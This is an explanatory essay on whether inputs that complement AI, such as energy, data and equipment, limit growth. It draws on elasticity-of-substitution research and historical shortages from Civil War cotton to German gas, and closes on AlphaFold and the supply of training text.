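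Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, builds a model on this difference. Each machine needs a fixed amount of energy, and research can lower that amount only in the next generation of machines. Economists call such models "putty-clay" because a machine's design can change only before it is built. In the short run, nothing in the model can replace energy, but in the long run energy's share of spending is constant, as it would be if σ were 1.

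Assuming that long-run substitution is possible immediately can greatly understate the cost of cutting energy use. Casey considers a target of cutting US energy use to 60% of its 2005 level by 2055. In a standard model with σ = 1 at all times, taxes must raise the price of energy by 136% to meet the target. In the putty-clay model, they must raise it by 273%, and the loss of consumption is more than three times as large.

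Casey also finds that a single improvement in energy efficiency, without a higher energy price, weakens the incentive for the next one. Energy use falls at first but later rises above where it would have been, and the total ends up the same. That is a failure for climate policy, but it suits someone who wants to produce as much as possible from a limited input, because they get more output from the same total.

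In the two-input example, moving from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 would raise the output of a hundred units of intelligence from 1.98 to 10 and remove the ceiling on output. So forecasts that use a fixed σ well below one could be about right for the next few years but too pessimistic for the next few decades. How soon they become too pessimistic depends on how quickly people invent and install new methods. The best-studied case is energy.

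### Energy after the oil shocks

Oil prices jumped within months in 1973 and again at the end of the decade. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses US data starting in 1949 to examine how the economy responded. It combines oil, coal and natural gas into one index of fossil energy and tracks its price, the quantity used, and its share of output.

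The share moved closely with the price. It was about 3% in 1949, fell slowly until the first shock, rose steeply, and fell again from 1981 until the late 1990s. This pattern shows the short-run elasticity. If the price doubled and users could easily switch away from fossil energy, they would buy less of it and its share would hardly change. The share would roughly double if they could not switch at all, because they would go on buying as much as before.

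Hassler and colleagues fitted a CES production function with two inputs, fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour, each with its own technology level. They first assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.02, then estimated it with a full model in which the direction of research responds to prices. One statistical method gave 0.054 and another gave 0.005. These values imply that US producers could hardly replace fossil energy with anything else within a single year. Studies that look five years ahead typically use values of about 0.5.

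With the elasticity fixed at 0.02, each technology level could be calculated from the prices and quantities. Energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, but by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. By 2009, each unit of energy did almost 2.5 times as much work as in 1973. As energy saving sped up, growth in the efficiency of capital and labour slowed, which suggests that inventors had shifted their efforts from saving capital and labour to saving energy.

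The turn in the 1970s is striking, but the measure includes more than invention. At an elasticity this low, "energy-saving technology" is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil energy, which also rises when an economy shifts from factories to offices or from coal to nuclear power. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but weaker turn, so the growth of services can't explain all of it. Using US data, Casey also attributes most of the fall in energy use per unit of output to machines and appliances that need less energy, and less to changes in energy sources.

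To look ahead, the full model assumes a fixed amount of research that society divides between saving energy and improving the use of capital and labour. As energy gets scarcer, its cost share rises and more research goes to saving it. This stops when moving a little more research would gain as much on one side as it lost on the other. By their estimates, at that point, giving up 1% in the growth factor of capital and labour efficiency buys 13.7% in that of energy efficiency. The two sides balance when energy's share is:

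s = 1/(1 + 13.7) = 6.8%

When energy's share is 6.8%, a 13.7% gain in energy efficiency raises output by 13.7 × 0.068, or about 0.93%, and a 1% loss of efficiency in everything else lowers it by the same amount. The calculation doesn't depend on how much fossil fuel is left in the ground. If research couldn't change direction and energy-saving technology grew too slowly, energy's share would instead rise towards 100%.

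Consumption in the model keeps growing at 1.94% a year, only slightly below its past rate. The adjustment is slow, and in a simulation starting in 2015, fossil energy use rises for 17 years before it falls.

The qualitative result is more certain than the 6.8% figure. When Hassler and colleagues estimated the trade-off from slower movements in the data, they got a long-run energy share of about 14%. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), keeps the main conclusion that growth can continue with a modest energy share even if energy prices rise forever. In a follow-up, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), they note that the prices of many natural resources have shown no upward trend over the long run, although they swing about as much as the US stock market. This pattern is consistent with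 shortages that are severe in the short run but that people later find ways around, though cheaper extraction would also hold prices down.

### What the energy case implies for AI

The energy case supports Amodei's view that a limit can be strict at first and much weaker later, but the pace is discouragingly slow. At 2.54% a year, it takes about 92 years for each unit of a scarce input to do ten times the work. In AI training, by contrast, a 700-fold saving in seven years means a tenfold saving roughly every two and a half years.

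The difference matters because intelligence is getting cheaper quickly. At Kording and Marinescu's estimated rate, a fixed budget buys a hundred times as much AI in a little over three years. If that gives a hundred times the intelligence, and people learn to save data over the same period at the pace of energy saving after 1973, output in the example would reach 2.15 instead of 1.98. At the pace of algorithmic progress since 2019, it would reach about 37.

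Most scarce inputs probably fall between these speeds. Algorithms are unusually easy to improve because a new one runs on existing chips, while an efficient furnace helps only after someone has built and installed it. The 700-fold figure also describes an old and fairly easy target. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process.

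Fossil energy was also a small part of the economy, so its scarcity was easier to cope with. The inputs that complement intelligence are a much larger part. If cognitive work earns a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, all other inputs earn two thirds, and a slow response to their scarcity would hold back far more output.

Cheap intelligence could increase the total amount of research, which Hassler and colleagues hold fixed in the oil case. With a fixed total, more research on saving energy leaves less for everything else. They estimate that raising growth in energy efficiency from 0.1% to 2.54% a year lowers annual growth in the efficiency of capital and labour by about 0.17 percentage points. If the total grew, inventors could work on data, materials and energy at once, as long as their research was not itself short of laboratories or test results.

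AI companies can also buy more of the inputs they lack. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on chips and data that improve the AI further. They think this loop is clearly already operating in AI companies. It works only if someone can sell the missing input.

### When the response fails

Some inputs have no price. A company waiting for a permit might pay millions for a decision one year earlier, but it can't legally buy one, and an agency that decides faster earns nothing from the companies it helps. Similarly, a hospital can buy a diagnostic system but not its patients' trust in it. Koren and colleagues' model shows that a shortage can have a "shadow price", the output gained by easing it a little, whether or not anyone charges for it. A high shadow price gives the people who suffer from the shortage a reason to act, but an inventor who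 eased it for everyone might collect little of the benefit. Politics or regulation therefore has to provide the incentive to ease these shortages that prices provide for energy.

Savings can also run out. If half the data in the example is wasted, eliminating all the waste raises B only to 2 and output to 3.9. Even without such a limit, savings get harder to find because the best ideas tend to come first. In *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To*, Popp finds diminishing returns to energy research over time and within a single year, so spending ten times as much in one year produces less than ten times the progress. In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), he concludes that higher energy prices should increase energy-saving research immediately, but the increase may not last.

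A new bottleneck may take over once people have dealt with the old one. Suppose production also requires equipment, and the three inputs have equal weights:

Y = 1/((1/3)/I + (1/3)/(B × D) + (1/3)/E)

With 100 units of intelligence and one each of data and equipment (E), output is 1.49. Making data ten times as productive raises output to 2.70, an 81% gain, compared with a ninefold increase in the two-input case. Equipment's cost share rises from about half to 90%, so inventors have a strong reason to work on equipment next. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a similar problem between industries, where slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it and creates more bottlenecks in those sectors.

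Relaxing the first bottleneck is still useful. In the example, a tenfold improvement in equipment alone would also raise output only to 2.70, but improving both raises it to 14.3. People who judge each invention separately would underestimate what the two achieve together, though they would be right to expect disappointing results until the second one arrived.

### Can cheap intelligence shorten the long run?

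The low short-run elasticities would matter little if AI could redesign production quickly enough. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could happen in AI research. It draws on Charles Jones's hypothesis that elasticities are higher in the long run because people invent methods suited to the inputs they have. AIs that do research at high speed might find those methods in days or weeks instead of years. They could stop unpromising experiments early, and each improvement in algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips.

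Forethought also argues that progress in algorithms does not depend only on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. The number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing. If these experiments were a bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against the near-zero elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is weaker against a moderate elasticity, because AI companies also hired many more researchers in those years and might have progressed faster with more such experiments.

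Forethought guesses that σ between AI research labour and computing is between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, unlimited intelligence could speed up software progress about 32-fold with computing held fixed. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could multiply their effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware. It also warns that economists have mostly measured σ where the ratio of inputs varied by about a factor of two, so any forecast for a change of several orders of magnitude is a huge extrapolation. This is also true of forecasts that use optimistic values of σ.

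*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecast in which automated AI engineers solve all the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything. Outside software, though, a new method still has to be tested and adopted after it is invented. Suppose a new industrial process takes five years to invent, three to test, and twelve to spread as firms replace their old equipment. Inventing it ten times faster shortens the total from 20 years to 15.5.

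The other stages are not completely fixed. Popp gives two explanations for why new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One is that people haven't heard of them, and AI could help inform people at little cost. The other is that firms differ, and many gain too little from a new technology to justify buying it until it gets better or cheaper.

Better inventions can speed up the replacement of old machines. A firm has reason to scrap a working machine only when buying and running a new one costs less than just running the old one. If the old machine costs $10 an hour to run, and the new one costs $11 an hour ($4 to buy and $7 to run), the firm does best to wait until the old one wears out. If further research cuts the new machine's running cost to $5, its full cost falls to $9 and the firm should replace the old one at once. More intelligence can therefore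 speed up replacement as well as invention.

But if every firm orders the new machine in the same year, the factory that makes it becomes the bottleneck. Expanding that factory takes machine tools, materials and construction workers, and each of these may depend on an invention or investment of its own. Cheap intelligence can work on all of these problems at once, but it saves the least time when one solution has to be built before anyone can start testing the next.

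## Past shortages that technology eased, and some it did not

Past shortages give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. People had to work out a solution and then build it, and better thinking might have shortened the first step. Some attempts failed, and when one succeeded, people usually then ran short of something else.

### British cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 cotton textiles were Britain's largest export. The mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the southern United States and 17% from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The mills' output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut. India's share of Britain's cotton imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862. Hanlon (2014) used this shock to study how inventors respond when an industry has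 to switch inputs, in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*.

Indian cotton was a poor replacement. Its seeds were small and stuck firmly to the fibre, and American gins (machines that remove the seeds) cut the fibres. Exporters pressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier. So the industry needed better gins, better openers and scutchers to loosen and beat the fibre, and better carding machines to take out the remaining dirt.

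Hanlon collected British patent applications from 1855 to 1876 and compared these three kinds of machine with 19 other categories of preparation and spinning technology. Before the war, the three accounted for about 4–6% of the patents. Their share passed 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. Relative to the other categories, patenting in the three roughly tripled. Hanlon also tested every possible set of three from the 22 categories, and almost none showed a rise as large.

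Since many patents are worthless, he also counted those whose owners paid to keep them past the third year. Renewal cost £50, twice the application fee, according to Hanlon's *Supplement to "Necessity Is the Mother of Invention"* (2015), and fewer than a fifth of owners paid it. The number of these patents rose at least as strongly, though his most cautious test can't rule out that the rise was due to chance.

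The simplest improvements came first. One large machine maker, Dobson & Barlow, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned. Gins took longer because they needed new designs. Dobson & Barlow had apparently made none before the war, and it went through four types in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–68.

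Prices provide separate evidence. An input normally gets cheaper relative to its rival as it becomes more plentiful, and the price of Indian cotton relative to American fell sharply until early 1862. It began to recover that October, reached its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed there or higher until the mid-1870s, even though Indian cotton was still far more plentiful relative to American than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American, but their relative prices mostly stayed low. Each had supplied only about 3% of Britain's cotton imports in 1860, too little to attract inventors. The recovery in the Indian price is therefore hard to explain by anything that affected all the alternatives to American cotton.

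The price recovery started before most of the new gins existed. Hanlon argues that this happened because traders could store cotton for up to a year and knew that better machines were coming. That is plausible, but it means the early price movements partly reflect expectations. He also leaves open whether machine makers improved simply through practice with Indian cotton.

In the cotton case inventors worked on the plentiful input, whereas after the oil shocks they worked on the scarce one. The theory of directed technical change predicts both, because invention favors the plentiful input when inputs are close substitutes and the scarce one when they are complements. Indian and American cotton are substitutes, with estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) from about 2 to above 5. The cotton case is therefore good evidence that invention follows incentives, but weaker evidence about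 inputs that complement each other, as intelligence and data probably do.

Better machines made Indian cotton more useful but did not end the shortage. All kinds of cotton stayed expensive through 1865, and prices began to fall only in 1866, after the war. Peace brought back the American supply, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its pre-war level.

### Nitrogen from the air

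Farmers and explosives makers need nitrogen, but crops and most chemical processes can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. They need "fixed" nitrogen, bound to other elements in compounds such as nitrate and ammonia. Around 1900, industrial countries got much of their fixed nitrogen from nitrate deposits in Chile's Atacama Desert. In 1898, the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air.

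In 1909, Fritz Haber demonstrated a small apparatus that made ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the German chemical company BASF then took four years to turn his method into an industrial process. They ran thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. Hot hydrogen weakened the steel of the first reactors until they burst, so Bosch designed one with a soft-iron lining. BASF opened its first plant at Oppau, now part of Ludwigshafen, in 1913. A year later, Britain's wartime blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate.

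The Haber–Bosch process removed the limit that Crookes feared by making ammonia with nitrogen from the air, which is practically unlimited. But it needs high-pressure plants, a source of hydrogen and a lot of energy. The first plants used more than 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia. Engineers gradually brought that below 30 in the best modern ones, most of which get their hydrogen from natural gas. Even so, making ammonia takes 1–2% of the world's energy. Intelligence got around a scarce material here, as Amodei expects, but the new method made food production depend on energy.

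### Rubber without Asia

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all US imports of natural rubber. The United States had effectively no source of its own, and its army needed tyres. The government tried to reduce rubber use while it built an industry to make a substitute. The Rubber Survey Committee, which President Roosevelt appointed that summer, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. It also recommended rationing petrol nationwide, even where it was plentiful, because people who drove less wore out fewer tyres.

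The replacement for natural rubber was a synthetic made from butadiene and styrene, which German chemists had developed before the war. The US made 3,721 tons of the main type in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 756,042 in 1945, according to PSLC, an educational site about polymers. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that the government controlled around 51 plants and that companies and universities shared their patents. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, construction of the first butadiene unit at Institute, West Virginia, began in April 1942, and the unit was running by January 1943.

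Ten months is very fast for a chemical plant, but the work could have begun earlier. In August 1940, companies brought the government preliminary plans for making 100,000 tons a year, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*, although they still had technical questions to settle. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the danger was widely foreseen, and that Jesse Jones, the official in charge of the relevant federal lending, was slow to act. Stockpiling rubber or growing guayule, a desert shrub that contains it, could also have reduced the risk. In Field's account, the resulting "famine" hurt wartime productivity and military capability.

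The United States spent as much on the rubber programme as on the atomic bomb, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Synthetic rubber depended on supplies of butadiene and styrene, and it did not fully replace natural rubber. Time's *Post-Baruch Report* noted during the war that each synthetic was better than natural rubber for at least one use, but that none was perfect.

Wartime aircraft production is a more favourable example of learning under pressure. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes research showing that aircraft makers became more productive as orders grew, especially those already close to capacity. They largely copied methods proven in other industries, such as production lines. Field finds, however, that productivity in US manufacturing as a whole fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories had to switch suddenly to new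 products. A country can therefore solve its most pressing shortage while becoming less efficient in much of its other production.

### Germany without Russian gas

Historians assessed the responses to the cotton and rubber shortages long afterwards, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, economists had to predict how Germany would cope without Russian gas. Germany was importing about 55% of its gas from Russia, and the head of BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy. A group of economists including Ben Moll, who later bet against explosive AI-driven growth, predicted that a cutoff would reduce output by 1–3% in the first year. Studies financed by unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%.

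The disagreement was mainly about the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, work through the case of a 20% cut in gas, which accounts for about 1% of German spending. If σ is exactly zero, output also falls by 20%. If σ is 0.05, then:

Output left = [0.01 × 0.8^(−19) + 0.99]^(−1/19) = 0.973

The loss is only 2.7% at σ = 0.05, and it would be 0.2% at σ = 1. So even a very small ability to substitute removes most of the damage, as long as the scarce input makes up a small share of costs. If that share were 2%, the loss at σ = 0.05 would be about 4.5%.

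Russia began cutting deliveries in June 2022 and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. German GDP grew by about 1.9% for 2022 as a whole, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't show what would have happened if Russian gas had kept flowing, but they are very hard to reconcile with a loss of 12%. Moll and colleagues had taken part in the debate they were judging, but the official statistics support them on this point.

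Gas use between July 2022 and March 2023 was 20% below its average in the same months of 2019–21. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Power stations used only 2% less, far short of the 45% cut the forecast had assumed, because French nuclear plants and European hydropower were producing unusually little. Mild weather explains less than 13% of the total saving in 2022.

Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4% at its peak while use fell by a fifth, so its price must have risen about fivefold. That implies a σ of about 0.14 and, in the formula above, an output loss of about 0.5%. The estimate is crude because many users had contracts at lower prices, and some saved gas because of public appeals. But it fits the evidence from the oil shocks that users can replace some energy within a year, but very little.

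Technology played a small part in this. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33% of Germany's previous gas use, more than the entire saving. Norway sent more gas through its pipelines, and European buyers paid extremely high prices to divert tankers of liquefied gas from other destinations. BASF cut ammonia production at Ludwigshafen, where Bosch's process had begun, and instead made ammonia at plants abroad or bought it. Outbidding other countries can relieve one country's shortage but not a global one.

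The economic costs also lasted beyond the first winter. Output in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by 15.2% between February 2022 and March 2026, and in industry as a whole by 9.5%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. Moll and colleagues had found that production outside the energy-intensive sectors declined only slightly at first. If each sector's share of industrial output is the same as in 2015, output in the rest of industry has since fallen by about 8%. Energy is only one possible cause, and Clean Energy Wire's *German industry used less energy in 2025 amid high prices* (2026) also lists weak global demand, Chinese competition and US tariffs. Whatever the cause, part of the energy saving in the national figures comes from lost production.

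Germany replaced its dependence on Russia with greater exposure to world energy markets. In March 2026, the conflict in Iran and the Middle East raised the price of almost all energy products in Germany. Destatis' *Producer prices in March 2026* (2026) reports that industrial producer prices rose 2.5% in a month, the largest increase since August 2022.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

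American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but in 1900 motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove their machines, according to work by the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Factories lacked a way of organising production that made good use of the motor.

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts, usually overhead, and belts carried power from them to each machine. When firms first bought electric motors, they often used them to turn sections of the old shafts, a system called group drive. That saved some energy but left the factory as it was. Later, under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the others.

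David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the gains from electrification to the 1920s. US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital also became more productive where electrification had gone further.

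Firms had sensible reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914–17, when large regional utilities replaced many small generators. These utilities grew partly because political changes freed them from regulation by individual towns. Labour also became more expensive after mass immigration from Europe ended. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade before, which gave firms more reason to reorganise. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation. Electrified plants also depended more on experienced, reliable workers, because one mistake could disrupt a continuous flow of production.

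In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defends the comparison with computers against sceptics who think the two technologies spread quite differently. Direct evidence on computers does show a similar but shorter delay. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied 527 large US firms and found that computers contributed up to five times as much to growth over five to seven years as over one year.

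Part of the lag comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose a firm makes 100 units with 100 hours of work and then moves 10 of those hours to redesigning its process. It now makes 90 units, so its productivity seems to fall by 10%, although the new process is a valuable asset. If the redesign later lets it make 115 units in 100 hours, productivity seems to jump by 28%, when the real improvement over the old process is 15%. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the unrecorded investments that accompany computers and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. The estimate depends on inferring the size of those investments from firms' stock-market values. If it is even roughly right, weak productivity statistics in the early years of AI would be poor evidence that firms are gaining nothing.

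### Shortages that lasted

The main cases so far all ended with some relief, which makes them an unrepresentative sample. Historians write about shortages that led to famous inventions. When nobody finds a way around a limit, people often do without and stop calling it a shortage. Suppose people eased 30 of 100 shortages within ten years, and historians described 27 of those successes but only 7 of the 70 failures. The success rate among the shortages they described would be 79%, when the true rate is 30%. No one knows the real proportions, so a handful of successes can show that a response is possible but not how likely it is.

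Henry Ford's attempt to secure his own supply of rubber failed. In 1928 he began a huge plantation in the Brazilian Amazon, the rubber tree's native region, but disease and insects ruined the trees, and his company sold the land back to Brazil at a large loss in 1945. South American leaf blight, a fungus that spreads quickly between closely planted trees, has prevented large plantations across much of the region ever since. Most natural rubber now comes from Asia, where the fungus has not become established.

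There is still no licensed HIV vaccine, despite strong motives to develop one. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers spent the next four decades on candidates, but none worked well enough to license. The virus mutates quickly and hides its genes inside the patient's cells. Drugs eventually solved part of the problem. Combinations introduced in the mid-1990s keep infected people alive, and other drugs now prevent infection, but people have to keep taking them and health systems have to keep paying for them.

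Clancy argues that such differences arise because invention needs existing knowledge as well as necessity. Wartime radar, the atomic bomb and the Covid vaccines all relied on earlier basic science, while most attempts to treat Covid with existing drugs failed. Successful responses to a crisis may therefore look faster than they were, because people time them from the start of the shortage and leave out the decades of research before it.

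One way to reduce the selection problem is to choose a shock first and then follow everything it affected. The Civil War made three foreign cottons relatively more plentiful, but inventors worked on only one. The German gas crisis produced large savings in industry but almost none in power generation. Another way is to look at all the resources with long price records. Hassler and colleagues do this and find no general upward trend in prices. Their sample is much broader, but it leaves out things that people don't buy and sell, such as permits, trust and missing scientific knowledge, for which the record may well be worse.

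### How much was thinking and how much was building

| Case | Working method available | Large effect | What took most of the time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton | Simple changes from 1861 | 1862–63 | Designing gins, altering and making machines |
| Fixed nitrogen | 1909 | From 1913 | Testing catalysts, designing and building reactors |
| Synthetic rubber | Before the war | 1943–44 | Deciding to build, then construction |
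| Russian gas | Before the cutoff | Winter of 2022–23 | Finding other supplies and cutting use |
| Factory electricity | 1880s | 1920s | Cheaper power, replacing plants, new layouts |
| HIV vaccine | None | None | Research and clinical trials |

Shortages took months to ease when people could buy what they needed elsewhere, a few years when they had to build an industry around a known method, and decades when they had to replace most of a country's factories. This comparison covers very few cases, but the differences fit what each response physically required.

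The time that more intelligence could have saved differs just as much. Haber's demonstration came 11 years after Crookes's warning, and the first plant four years after that. If chemists had reached Haber's result ten times as fast, with nothing else changed, the total would have fallen from 15 years to about five. AI might also have shortened the last four years by suggesting better catalysts and reactor designs, although they would still have needed testing at high pressure. Ten times as much chemical insight in August 1940 would have done much less for American rubber. Some technical questions were still open, but the government waited about 20 months before construction began at Institute, and the plants then took time to build.

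The causes of slow electrification are harder to separate. Better advice could have shown managers in 1900 how to lay out a factory for unit drive, and AI can give such advice cheaply. It would not have lowered the price of electricity or made old buildings wear out sooner, so many owners would still have been right to wait. Missing knowledge was the only obstacle to an HIV vaccine, but researchers had to get much of that knowledge from trials that followed thousands of people for years.

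Building time can also be shortened. The butadiene unit at Institute, West Virginia, took less than ten months to build because the government was willing to spend as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb, ration petrol nationwide and make competitors share their patents. Few companies facing an ordinary shortage would have that much money or power.

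## Data as a limit, and how AI can supply it

Much of the knowledge missing for an HIV vaccine could come only from trials in people. In other cases the facts exist, but only in a noisy form, in a company's files, or in the habits of a skilled worker. AI can ease some of these shortages much more than others.

### Four kinds of missing data

Some data is missing because nobody has ever made the measurement. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where theories outnumber the results that could separate them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for weighing evidence, explains why harder thinking can't fill this gap:

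Odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose theories A and B predict every result so far equally well and differ only at energies that no accelerator has reached. The ratio in brackets is then 1, so the existing data doesn't change the odds, no matter how clever the physicist is. A better physicist might notice that A contradicts itself, or find an old measurement on which the two theories disagree. Otherwise, physicists need a new measurement to choose between them.

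In biology, the usual complaint is that people have measured things badly. Amodei once collected data on proteins by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. He recalls that even huge datasets didn't show which type of cell, or which part of the cell, a protein came from. Suppose a tissue sample contains an average of 50 units of a protein per cell. Every cell might hold 50 units, or half might hold 100 and the rest none. A thousand more samples of the same kind would make the average more precise but wouldn't distinguish between the two cases. An instrument that measured single cells could do so with a few dozen cells.

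Other data exists, but its owners keep it private. Drug companies hold many unpublished protein structures, and laboratories seldom publish failed experiments. AI developers can pay for access, or train a model inside each company and share only the updated model. Privacy rules also cause delays. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that approval to use protected genomic data takes many months.

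The remaining kind is know-how that skilled people use every day but have never written down.

AI can learn more from existing data, predict what people used to measure, generate artificial data, pick more informative experiments and help to invent instruments. Amodei emphasizes new instruments and methods. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, often a measurement tool or a way to intervene precisely in cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He also guesses that a tenfold speed-up is possible, partly because the same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. But a researcher with one big discovery also attracts money, equipment and good students, which would help with the next one. And even if AI helps to invent an instrument, someone must build it before it produces any data.

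### Choosing the next measurement

If one of 1,024 compounds is active, a lab can find it in ten tests by testing half of the remaining candidates together each time. Each test depends on the result of the one before, so if a test takes a week, the search takes ten weeks.

A better design takes one week. The laboratory numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. It puts every compound whose first digit is 1 into the first mixture, every compound whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on, then tests all ten mixtures at once. The results, read in order with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, give the active compound's number in binary. If tests sometimes fail, or several compounds are active, the laboratory needs more mixtures but can still save a lot of time.

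Choosing what to measure matters as much as choosing how to arrange the tests. Suppose two theories make predictions that are 0.2 units apart in one experiment and 4 units apart in another, and a single measurement in either has a typical error of 1. Averaging n measurements divides the error by √n. To make the gap four times the error, a laboratory needs 400 measurements in the first experiment but only one in the second. AI can work out what each theory predicts for thousands of possible experiments before a laboratory runs any of them. This helps only if the predictions are far apart in at least one affordable experiment, which may not be the case in particle physics.

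### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI predicting what people used to measure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, biologists usually had to crystallize the protein and scatter X-rays from the crystal. This could take months or years, and often the crystal never formed.

Since 1971, researchers have deposited the protein structures they determine in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded at predicting protein structures in 2020. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing those 170,000 would cost about $17 billion.

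AlphaFold also draws on public databases of protein sequences from many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across species are probably close to each other. To get more training data, DeepMind used an early version of the model to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained the final model on both these and the real structures.

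Every two years, teams compete to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold typically misplaced a protein's backbone by about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large. By 2022, the public could download AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had solved in fifty years.

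The number of proteins with predicted structures overstates the gain, because not every prediction is useful. Experimentally determined structures had covered about 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. Many of the remaining amino acids are in stretches that probably have no fixed shape.

Experimenters still have work to do after AlphaFold. They often save time by starting from its predictions, but they also check whether those predictions are right. AlphaFold 2 predicts a single still shape, while many proteins work by switching between several. It also doesn't model drug molecules. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts where a drug sits on a protein, but a chemist also needs to know how tightly it binds. Even a drug that binds tightly may never reach the right tissue, or may do harm when it gets there.

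Most of these gaps come from the training data. Crystals hold proteins still, so the archive contains little about motion, and few of its structures come with a measurement of binding strength. Several projects are now collecting the missing data. In 2025 the British government funded OpenBind, which aims to produce 20 times as much data on how drugs attach to proteins as the world had collected in 50 years. Drug companies including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson have begun to train a shared model on their private protein structures without showing each other the structures. Another 2025 dataset, Tahoe-100M, records how about 100 million cancer cells responded to more than a thousand drugs, although a drug's effect on cells in a dish can differ greatly from its effect on a patient.

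AlphaFold relied on a large stock of existing measurements to predict many more protein structures. Few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, where thousands of laboratories have recorded the same kind of result in the same format for decades. A project that collects data for AI from the start should take much less than fifty years, but someone still has to pay for the measurements.

### The text that trains AI

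AI developers have faced a data shortage of their own. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when developers would have used all the public text that people have written. In their 2024 revision, they estimated that the searchable web held about 510 trillion tokens of text. After they discarded poor text and allowed for several passes over the rest, the equivalent of about 400 trillion remained. The largest training sets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which gives the median forecast of 2028. The full range was 2026 to 2032.

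Demand for text is growing so fast that doubling the supply would delay the date when it runs out by less than ten months. Developers have looked for more anyway. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reported that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million old books at a time. At 100,000 words each, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. The books may be worth buying for their quality, but they can't replace the web as a source of text.

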